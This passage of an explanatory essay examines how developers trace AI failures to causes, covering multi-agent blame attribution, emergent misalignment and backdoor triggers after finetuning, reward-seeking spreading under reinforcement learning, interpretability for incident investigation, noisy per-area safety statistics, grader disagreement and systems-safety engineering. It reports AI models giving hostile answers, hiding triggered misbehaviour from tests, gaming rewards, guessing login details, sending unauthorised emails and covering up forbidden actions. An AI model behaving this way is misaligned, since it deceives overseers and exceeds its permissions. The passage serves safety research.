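Chen, Wang and colleagues also let the method rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction helped, and step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns directly test whether a step meets the definition of a decisive error, but agents can behave differently each time, so a single success is weak evidence. If the system succeeds in four of ten reruns without the correction and nine of ten with it, the company has much better evidence that the correction helped.

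These figures come from tests in which the method was given the right answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy from the full logs fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A safety team may know that an answer was harmful without knowing what a good answer would have been, so the lower figure is often more relevant.

### Why long logs are harder

In one group of runs with planted errors, BLADE found the right step 78.8% of the time when the agents took four to seven steps, but only 56.1% of the time when they took more. Accuracy falls partly because a longer log has more steps to choose from. Random guessing is right 19.1% of the time on the short Who&When logs and 4.2% on the long ones. Relative to chance, EMFA does better on the long logs, but that does little to help a team that receives a wrong report.

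Language models also have trouble retrieving one detail from a long text, as Zhang and colleagues note. And when a run is long, the error may be far from the first visible sign of it. In tests on Magentic-One, in which one agent directs several specialists, the main method that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early error, such as a badly divided task, can look sensible until later work fails, while a late one often leaves a clear contradiction or a failed action.

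### A hundred failures and four teams

Suppose the homework company has 100 failed runs and traces them using a method with BLADE's average accuracy. The method would name the right agent in about 67 cases and the right step in about 58. About 33 failures would therefore go to the wrong team, and about nine more would go to the right team with the wrong step. If the failures resembled the long logs in Who&When, 41 would go to the wrong team, 28 would go to the right team with the wrong step, and 31 would go to the right team with the right step.

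One such result is too little evidence to justify disciplining a team, or even rewriting an agent. Totals over many failures are more useful. Suppose the searcher caused 40 of 100 failures and the other three agents caused 20 each. A method that is right two-thirds of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other agents, would blame the searcher for about 33 failures and each of the others for about 22. The searcher would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 20 failures to 11. About 80% of the failures blamed on the searcher would be its own, compared with 60% for each of the other agents.

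Assuming that mistakes fall evenly is optimistic. Late errors are easier to spot, so a method might regularly attribute failures to the checker when the planner caused them. Collecting more cases would then only make the wrong answer look more certain. The company could guard against this by having people diagnose a random sample, though Jiang and colleagues cite estimates that this takes from several minutes to tens of minutes per failure. Running BLADE on all 1,228 failures cost about $1.90, so its suggestions are a cheap way to decide where a person should look first.

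### When the parts share their weights

Suppose the company traces a failure to the writer, which is a language model with some instructions. If the instructions are sound, the cause must be somewhere in the model. The team can't edit how the model handles medicine doses in isolation, because its behaviours share the same weights.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) summed up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to a system's inputs, training data and settings. If the behaviour of one input changes, retraining may alter how much weight the model gives to all the others.

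Suppose a simple model uses two signals, late-night messages and words about sadness, to estimate whether a pupil needs help. The two usually occur together, so training gives each a weight of 0.5. Then the time stamps break, and engineers retrain the model without them. The weight on sad words rises to about 1. A pupil who writes a sad poem at noon used to score 0.5 and now scores about 1, although nobody meant to change how the model treats sad words.

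The slogan is an exaggeration, since many changes have little effect elsewhere. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations like their blackmail tests, its behavior in other situations changed little. But developers can't tell in advance which changes will have wider effects.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

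The researchers also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Neither group showed the broad misalignment. So the flaws in the code alone don't explain the result, and the original model may have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It also gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a safety test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

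Later work produced the effect with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

Such a model is an extreme case of one fault showing up in several hazard areas. Its scores for violence, self-harm and fraud might all get worse because of coding examples that none of the teams responsible for those areas owned.

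In these experiments the cause was easy to find because the researchers had changed only one thing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after such training and found a pattern, associated with morally dubious characters, that strongly controlled the effect. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour, even though the problem had spread widely.

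In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a similar comparison neuron by neuron, using models that researchers had trained to misbehave, including some with emergent misalignment. They found that the neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared only to hide it. A better test score after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the cause is gone.

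### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model can learn the wrong habit this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

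*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same thing in a small simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had an extra trait, and the simulation varied how closely that trait was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training couldn't spread it.

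The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows under a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and moves towards those that score above average. Apart from a constant that depends on the training recipe, it amounts to this:

growth = π × (1 − π) × g

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and g is how much higher those responses score, on average, than the rest. Growth means the rise in the log-odds of the behaviour. Suppose 10% of the homework helper's answers flatter the pupil, and they score 0.2 higher because the clearest answers also tend to be flattering. The growth is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Once half of the answers flatter, the growth is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, nearly three times as large. Flattery increases even though nobody rewarded it and no single training example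 is at fault.

The report used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve during training. After fitting the constant on one run, the researchers found a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains across 318 runs. That is a good result, but it concerns gains in reward, which developers already measure. The equation would not include a harmful trait that nobody has thought to measure.

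Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they confirmed it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. They want developers to be able to find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait instead of arguing about causes in words.

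The framework also predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which more varied training allows such reward-seeking to start out rarer and still dominate by the end. If a trait spreads because it helps slightly in hundreds of training tasks, removing any one task would hardly reduce it. Developers could still trace the trait to the training as a whole and change that training, but they would have no single faulty part to fix.

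### Why not read the model like a program?

Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, hoped to read a neural network as people read a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson describe two obstacles in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). First, a single neuron contributes to several unrelated features of the computation, depending on the context. Second, even with a perfect list of features, some of the connections between them would be by-products of packing so many features into a limited space. These connections are useless or even harmful, but someone reading the weights could mistake them for part of the mechanism.

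Researchers have still traced some narrow failures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. They found one internal feature, related to refusal, that kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. This is close to finding a faulty line of code, but the feature presumably also helps the model refuse harmful requests, so a developer couldn't simply delete it.

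Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult, and that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate harmful actions that models have taken, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden behaviour. Another is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss a problem.

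The team still looks for the root causes of particular incidents. It asks, for example, what a model was representing internally when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced its decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Two leading teams have concluded that partial explanations are more worth pursuing for now. A complete account may still be possible, but a reporting system shouldn't depend on having one.

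### Acting without knowing the cause

A team can often act on a failure before it knows the cause. If the homework helper gives dangerous advice about medicines, the company can block those questions, send them to a person or withdraw the feature the same day, and investigate afterwards. Lindsey describes a similar use of interpretability. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, although the team there doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

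This approach suits failures that someone can recognise and stop before they do damage. A classifier can block a request for a weapon recipe even if nobody knows why the model would have answered it. Withdrawing a feature works when the failure occurs only in that feature. If an agent sends unauthorised emails, for example, the company can remove its access to email and leave the rest of the product running.

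Blocking a failure without knowing its cause usually blocks some legitimate use too, and can block a lot when the failure is rare. Suppose 100 of an AI helper's 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Knowing the cause might allow a narrower fix. For example, Anthropic found the training exercises that had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details and removed them from later runs.

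A safeguard can't stop a failure that nobody has noticed, or one that looks like normal behaviour, such as a subtle flaw in otherwise good code. It also doesn't help once someone has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without it. If a bad behaviour appears in every product that uses the model, as emergent misalignment might, there is no single feature to withdraw. The developer then has to retrain the model, replace it or take it out of service, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

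## What does one overall score hide, and when is a finer score only noise?

Suppose the homework company tests its helper on 3,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 30 hazard areas, and gets 30 harmful answers. The overall score is 99.0% safe whether the failures are spread evenly, one per area, or fall mostly in one area. If 24 of them concerned self-harm, the failure rate would be 24% in that area and about 0.2% across the other 2,900 prompts, and the company would have good reason not to offer the product to teenagers.

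Separate results for each area would distinguish the two cases, but each of the company's 30 scores would come from only 100 prompts, so some would look good or bad by chance. A breakdown is useful when the differences between areas are large compared with the error in each score. Otherwise, it can lead people to try to fix problems that don't exist.

### What readers can't see in an average

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that researchers should publish breakdowns alongside or instead of overall scores. Their main example is a program from the Gender Shades audit that classified 90% of the faces correctly but misclassified 34.5% of the darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

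An overall score also depends on which items the testers chose. If they had used only light-skinned faces, the program's accuracy would have risen sharply without any change to the program. Similarly, suppose the homework helper fails on 24% of self-harm prompts and the testers write 1,000 of those prompts instead of 100. They would count about 240 failures there and six elsewhere, or 246 in 3,900 prompts, and the score would fall from 99.0% to 93.7%.

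A simple average gives every task equal weight, often without anyone having chosen to weight them equally. Burnell and colleagues mention BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, in which understanding sports counts as much as reasoning about causes. In the homework company's test, a harmful answer about nerve agents counts as much as one about copyright.

Some weaknesses are visible only in individual test items. One AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found, and its developers couldn't easily explain why. Another program seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied on the backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. A breakdown by category would not have exposed this problem, because the score for ships would also have been high.

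Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to release the result for every item, with labels describing the item, so that others can group the items in their own way. They also ask researchers to explain how they combined the results, and want benchmarks to vary important features systematically. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. That figure is old and covers academic papers, not system cards. Safety evaluators also have reasons to withhold some items, because developers could train on published prompts and a harmful answer may contain dangerous instructions.

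### When the score stays the same but the failures change

The person who publishes a score is often not the one who relies on it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines the problems this can cause. Two inferences "compose" when the conclusion of one supplies the premise that the other needs. Suppose a developer shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm shows that its staff catch most errors in drafts from a research tool. Both findings may be sound, but they don't compose if the tool has to find the text itself. Companies once advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

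Publishing only an average can break the connection in the same way, because it discards details that the next person needs. Reynolds compares the scores of the same N items under two conditions, such as before and after an update. If δ₁ is the change in the first item's score, δ₂ the change in the second, and so on, the mean change is

L = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δN) ÷ N

Reynolds sets this beside a measure called item instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

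INS = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δN|) ÷ N

Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, and an update to the homework helper fixes all 30 failures but causes 30 new ones. The mean change is (30 − 30) ÷ 3,000 = 0, so the overall score is still 99.0%. The update changed 60 of the 3,000 scores, so item instability is 2%. If the old failures concerned copyright and the new ones concern self-harm, the update has made the product much more dangerous.

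Reynolds constructs three cases with 100 items each. The table also gives the average drop among the 10% of items that worsened most.

| Case | Mean change | Item instability | Average drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No item changes, but ten are very risky both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

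The mean change is zero in every row. Item instability reveals the movement in the middle row, but it can't distinguish the harmless top row from the dangerous bottom row. Ten items in the bottom row have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after, on a scale where 1 is the worst. A developer who reports only what changed since the last version would leave out a serious failure that was already present.

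The middle case also occurs in practice. In an experiment that Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between models' scores with and without it. The median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but the median item instability was 6.8 points. The comparisons reused many of the same questions and models, so they don't show how common this case is.

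Some changes in the results for individual prompts are random. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt half the time, the result for that prompt will differ between two runs half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The homework company would have to run each prompt several times before blaming the update for a particular failure.

Reynolds asks developers to keep enough detail for someone to check the claims others want to base on the results, rather than publish everything. Where the data are sensitive, an independent auditor could do the checking. That seems a reasonable compromise for safety tests, although it requires an auditor whom both sides trust.

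### A model that was "broadly comparable"

In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5's results on its standard safeguards tests as "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5. In long conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. On single requests, it gave slightly fewer harmless replies, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs.

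The summary fairly describes the whole set of tests, but it would be a poor guide for some customers. A company that sells software for locating phones, for example, would care most about the area that got worse. Anthropic gives the shifts in the same paragraph as the summary, so readers can see both.

As an agent, the model also improved on one measure and got worse on another. Anthropic tested it on coding and computer use without the finished product's additional safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both good and bad uses) more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. If Anthropic had averaged the two rates, the improvement would have hidden some of the deterioration.

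Small shifts in a score need more caution. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5's election integrity results were slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error. It doesn't say this about the results on surveillance and influence operations, which suggests those changes were larger. In Anthropic's earlier tests of long conversations about self-harm, each score had a margin of error of 14 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 20 points (14 × √2), so a fall from 80% to 65% could be due to chance.

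### How little 100 prompts can show

The homework company's overall failure rate is fairly precise. If the true rate is p, rates measured on n prompts typically differ from it by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a failure rate of 1% and 3,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 3,000), or 0.18 percentage points. A measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.18, or about 0.4 points. The company can report a failure rate of 1% plus or minus 0.4 points.

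This calculation assumes that the 3,000 results are independent. If many of the prompts are rewordings of one another, the company has learned less than it would have from 3,000 independent results. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a language model graded 54 answers to 18 test items. Reynolds treated answers to the same item as a group when calculating the margins of error. For four of the six kinds of label, the margins were then too wide to show whether the grader did better than one that always gave the same label.

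Now suppose one of the homework company's areas has four failures in 100 prompts. The true failure rate could be any rate p for which a result of 4% is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.04 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 100)

Solving this gives a range from about 1.6% to 9.8%. At a true rate of 1.6%, the standard error is 1.25 points, and 1.6 + 1.96 × 1.25 is about 4. At 9.8%, the standard error is 2.97 points, and 9.8 − 1.96 × 2.97 is also about 4. So the product might fail on anywhere from roughly one prompt in 60 to one in ten in this area.

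The lower end of the range is above 1%, so the area looks worse than average. But the company noticed this area because it had the most failures of the 30. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in every area. The chance of k failures among 100 prompts is then the number of ways to choose k prompts from 100, multiplied by 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The table applies this formula to all 30 areas.

| Failures in an area | Chance in any one area | Expected number of areas out of 30 |
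|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.60% | 11.0 |
| 1 | 36.97% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 18.49% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.10% | 1.8 |
| 4 or more | 1.84% | 0.6 |

An area has a 98.16% chance of showing three failures or fewer. The chance that all 30 do so is 0.9816³⁰, or about 57%, so there is about a 43% chance that at least one area shows four or more. A company with no weak area would therefore seem to find one in nearly half of its test runs.

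The mistake could then go uncorrected for a long time. The safety team might spend a month working on the supposedly weak area. In the next test, that area would probably show about one failure whatever the team did, and everyone would conclude that the work had succeeded.

Reynolds points out that picking the worst group and measuring it on the same results will exaggerate how bad it is. One solution is to choose the group using half of the results and measure it using the other half. The homework company could also write 100 new prompts for the area with four failures. If the true rate is 1%, the new prompts should produce about one failure, and if it is 4%, about four.

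The finding of 24 failures in one area still stands. If the true rate there were 1%, the chance of 24 or more failures would be practically zero. The likely range for the true rate is about 17% to 33%, so the company doesn't need better statistics before it acts.

### Clean records and surgeons

A result of no failures is also easy to misread. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through 100 prompts without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. An area with a perfect score might therefore still fail on up to about 3% of prompts, three times the company's average. A common shortcut for this limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts, so 1,000 prompts without a failure would leave rates up to about 0.3% possible.

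Even with a pass mark, a single defect can change the result. Reynolds invents a law firm that accepts a research tool only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the finished memos have serious defects. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper limit of 2.35%, so the tool passes, but two give 3.11%, which leaves the question open. Reynolds doesn't let the firm narrow the range by adding memos from a different test condition, because they wouldn't be evidence about the condition in question. The firm also rules out any memo with a citation that leads nowhere, but finding none in 200 doesn't establish that the rate is zero.

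Britain has faced the same difficulty with surgeons. The country's society for heart and chest surgery has reported the results of named surgeons since 2004, and the health service in England published results for ten specialties in 2013 (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021, *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*). The individual surgeon is a natural unit to report on because patients can choose a surgeon and hospitals can retrain one.

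*Individual surgeon mortality rates* calculates how often such rates would identify a dangerous surgeon. For hip replacements, weight-loss surgery and thyroid removal, the usual number of cases per surgeon was between 48 and 75. With so few cases, fewer than 20% of surgeons whose patients died at five times the average rate would stand out. For hip replacement, where about 0.4% of patients die, a dangerous surgeon would need more than 500 cases a year to have an 80% chance of being detected. Deaths after the other two operations are so rare that even a whole career would probably not provide enough cases.

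A surgeon with five times the average death rate for hip replacement would lose 2% of patients. Over 60 operations, that surgeon would have about a 30% chance of no deaths at all (0.98⁶⁰). A surgeon with the average rate of 0.4% would have a 21% chance of at least one death (1 − 0.996⁶⁰). So neither a clean record nor a single death is enough to judge a surgeon. The study concludes that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

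Measuring complications as well as deaths may not make individual scores reliable, even though complications are more common. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals that used seven outcome measures. The median reliability of these measures was 0.1, which means that about a tenth of the variation between physicians reflected real differences and the rest was noise.

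One response is to report on a larger unit. The British guidelines *Organisation and provision of head and neck cancer surgical services* say that reporting by individual surgeon is not "useful or valid" in that field, though they call for accurate data for comparing centres. A centre has more patients, so its figures are steadier. But they may hide one dangerous surgeon among several good ones, much as the score of 99.0% hides the self-harm failures.

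Published figures may also change how people behave. Most of the trainee surgeons who answered Ganeshan and Baburi's survey opposed publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons, and trainees associated the practice with avoiding risky patients and manipulating the figures. Only 17% of the 257 trainees responded, so their views may not be typical.

AI developers can collect more test data much more easily than hospitals can. The homework company can send its product another 1,000 prompts this afternoon, whereas a hospital can't arrange 500 extra hip replacements to find out whether a surgeon is safe.

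### More tests where harm is worst

The first remedy for a noisy breakdown is therefore to collect more results. If the company tests the suspicious area with 1,000 prompts and finds 40 failures, the measured rate is still 4%, but the likely range shrinks from 1.6–9.8% to 3.0–5.4%, so the company then knows the area is worse than average.

Running 1,000 prompts in each of the 30 areas would produce 30,000 answers, which may be more than the company can check. It could instead keep the total at 3,000 prompts and divide them unevenly, for example by giving 300 to each of the five areas where a harmful answer would do the most damage and 60 to each of the other 25. A perfect score would then rule out failure rates above about 1% in those five areas, but only above about 5% in the rest. This division is sensible if the five include self-harm and the 25 include copyright.

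The company can no longer pool the results without adjusting them. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% in the five important areas and 0.6% in the others. With equal numbers of prompts in each area, the overall rate is 1.0%. With the new division, there would be about 45 failures in the important areas and nine in the rest, or 1.8% overall. The product would seem to have got worse, although only the division of prompts had changed. To avoid this, the company can calculate a rate for each area and then combine the rates using fixed weights.

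Evaluators can also decide where to test while the evaluation is running. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a method that stops repeating a prompt once the model's behaviour on it is consistent, and stops testing a group of prompts once the estimate for the group is precise enough. The remaining tests go to the prompts and groups that are still uncertain. This saves money, but the most uncertain area is not always the most dangerous one. A model might be consistently safe on the first 60 prompts about nerve agents and fail on the 300th, so the company should set a minimum number of tests for dangerous areas in advance.

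### Allowing for many comparisons

More prompts won't remove all false alarms when a report compares 30 areas. Burnell and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons and deciding beforehand which features to examine. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. If the homework company accepts a 5% risk for the whole report, the risk allowed for each area is 5% ÷ 30, or about 0.17%.

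If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of five or more failures in 100 prompts is 0.34%, which is still too high. The chance of six or more is 0.05%. The company would therefore flag an area only if it had at least six failures. This would reduce the chance of any false alarm in the whole report from 43% to below 2%.

But the correction also makes real problems easier to miss. An area with a true failure rate of 4% has a 57% chance of producing four or more failures, but only a 21% chance of producing six or more. Missing a problem in a safety test can be much worse than spending an afternoon on unnecessary testing, whereas in academic research a false discovery is often the worse mistake. The company could write more prompts for any area with four or more failures, and require stronger evidence before saying that the area is worse than the others.

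Comparisons between versions have the same problem. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor in 16 areas and treats a change as real if it had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. If nothing has changed, the developer will still report 0.8 changes on average, with a 56% chance of reporting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

Luck can also produce false passes. Reynolds's law firm tests its tool in four situations and authorises only those that pass. The more situations it tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by chance. If a firm needs protection against this, Reynolds advises using limits that hold for all four situations together.

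### Pulling small areas towards the average

Another remedy is a hierarchical model, which uses the results from all areas to estimate the failure rate in each one. If a system fails about 1% of the time in 29 areas and four times in 100 in another, the true rate in that last area is more likely to be 2% than 6%.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out such a model for success rates, and it works equally well for failures. Each area has its own true rate, and these rates vary around a shared mean, μ. A second number, ν, describes how tightly they cluster. The best estimate for an area then comes out as

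estimate = (failures + μ × ν) ÷ (prompts + ν)

In effect, the model adds ν imaginary prompts to each area, with failures at the average rate μ. Suppose μ is 1% and ν is 200. The area with four failures then gets an estimate of (4 + 2) ÷ (100 + 200), or 2.0%, instead of 4%. The area's own results count for a third of the estimate and the average for two thirds. The likely range runs from below 1% to just under 4%, so the area may be no worse than the rest.

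An area with no failures gets an estimate of (0 + 2) ÷ 300, or about 0.7%, which is more believable than zero. The more prompts an area has, the less the average affects its estimate. With 40 failures in 1,000 prompts, the estimate is (40 + 2) ÷ 1,200, or 3.5%.

The company should not choose ν just because it likes the results. With ν at 200, the estimate for self-harm, which had 24 failures, would be 8.7%, making a disastrous result look moderate. The company would normally estimate ν from the spread of the results. Here the other areas had one failure or none, so the areas differ widely, and a simple fit gives a ν of about 4. The estimate for self-harm is then about 23%, almost the same as the raw figure.

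Which areas share a mean also matters. In the 2025 model, results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others only within the same domain. The homework company might let self-harm and disordered eating share a mean, and keep both apart from copyright. If it groups a dangerous area with many easy ones and has few results for the dangerous area, the model will make that area look safer than it is.

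*Knowing When to Stop* explains that partial pooling gives steadier estimates than treating each group separately, particularly when some groups have far fewer results than others. Partial pooling can also remove a finding. In Reynolds's 18-item pilot, the comparison of judges showed one striking difference, but the hierarchical model pulled it most of the way back to the group's average, and its range then included zero.

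Partial pooling is especially useful when more results are hard to collect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had help from a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks, in a trial that would be slow to repeat. The researchers fitted the tasks separately and with partial pooling, and chose a pooled model after checking how well each version predicted results not used to fit it. They kept the tasks separate when analysing how far people got within each one.

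A safety report could give the raw count of failures in each area beside the adjusted estimate. Engineers need the raw failures to learn what went wrong, and even one may deserve attention if it concerns a biological weapon. The adjusted estimate is better for deciding whether one area is really worse than another.

### More prompts can't correct the grader

All these calculations assume that the grader identifies harmful answers correctly. If it wrongly marks 1% of the 2,970 safe answers as harmful, that adds about 30 false failures and doubles the homework helper's measured failure rate to 2.0%. Testing ten times as many prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

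Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the grading matters. They took five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI providers' usage policies, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the model that grades the answers and the rules it follows. They then had 13 open models answer each prompt once, and every scorer graded all the answers. Because the scorers graded the same answers, random differences in the answers could not explain their disagreements.

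The answers to one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, produced these results:

| Scorer | Share of answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The highest figure comes from a scorer that treats almost any answer as unsafe, and the lowest from one that counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. The two figures are 85 points apart, so a margin of error of 0.4 points matters little.

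For eight of the 13 models, changing the scorer affected the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation in that rate was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because they tested so few models. The models were also small, and some of the scorers were several years old, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

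Models that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe kept roughly the same rank under most combinations, but those in the middle moved much more. One model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. A buyer could therefore trust a benchmark to exclude the worst model, but not to choose between two similar ones.

Splitting the results by hazard area solves this only for some areas. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order within an area. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other areas. So a model's privacy score depended more on which benchmark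 the testers used than on anything specific to privacy.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the areas by name, but two benchmarks may define "privacy" differently. When they read the prompts that caused the most disagreement, they found many borderline cases, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers counted any substantial explanation as harmful, while others counted only usable instructions. The homework company would have to choose between these rules before a failure rate for privacy could be meaningful, and publish its choice with the result.

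## Can every part pass its tests and the whole still be unsafe?

A company could test every part of its AI system, grade the results correctly and fix every fault it found, and the system might still do harm. Safety engineers have long argued this about aircraft, ships and chemical plants. If it is also true of AI, even good results for separate parts can't establish that the whole system is safe.

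### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known advocate of this view. Her textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires under the expected conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system and means avoiding accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Reliable brakes won't prevent a collision if the driver brakes too late, and a chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while releasing poison into its surroundings.

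*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes a crash in which the software worked as designed. An Airbus A320 has thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the plane on the ground. Using them in the air would be dangerous, so the software blocked them until it detected a landing, which it defined as at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In one unusual landing, the software did not deploy the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The plane overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. The software would have passed a test of whether it followed its rule, because the fault was in the rule itself.

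In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that most losses involving software happen when the program does what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it.

A group of people can cause an accident in a similar way. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer, who was supposed to check them, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and had no light to show whether they were open. The crew had also filled tanks to lower the bow, because the harbour's ramp didn't reach the upper car deck at that tide. The car deck had no dividers so that vehicles could drive on and off easily,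 but this also let water flow across it.

A sister ship had once sailed to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived safely, so the open doors alone don't explain the disaster. One crew member was asleep, which is an ordinary failure and makes the ferry a less clear example than the aircraft. But most of the decisions made sense to the people who made them, and nobody could see how they combined.

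Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on an estimate of the system's state and updates that estimate from feedback. The captain believed the doors were shut and had no feedback to correct him. An engineer using Leveson's approach would start from a state the ship must never enter, such as sailing with the doors open, and ask whether anyone had both the information and the power to prevent it.

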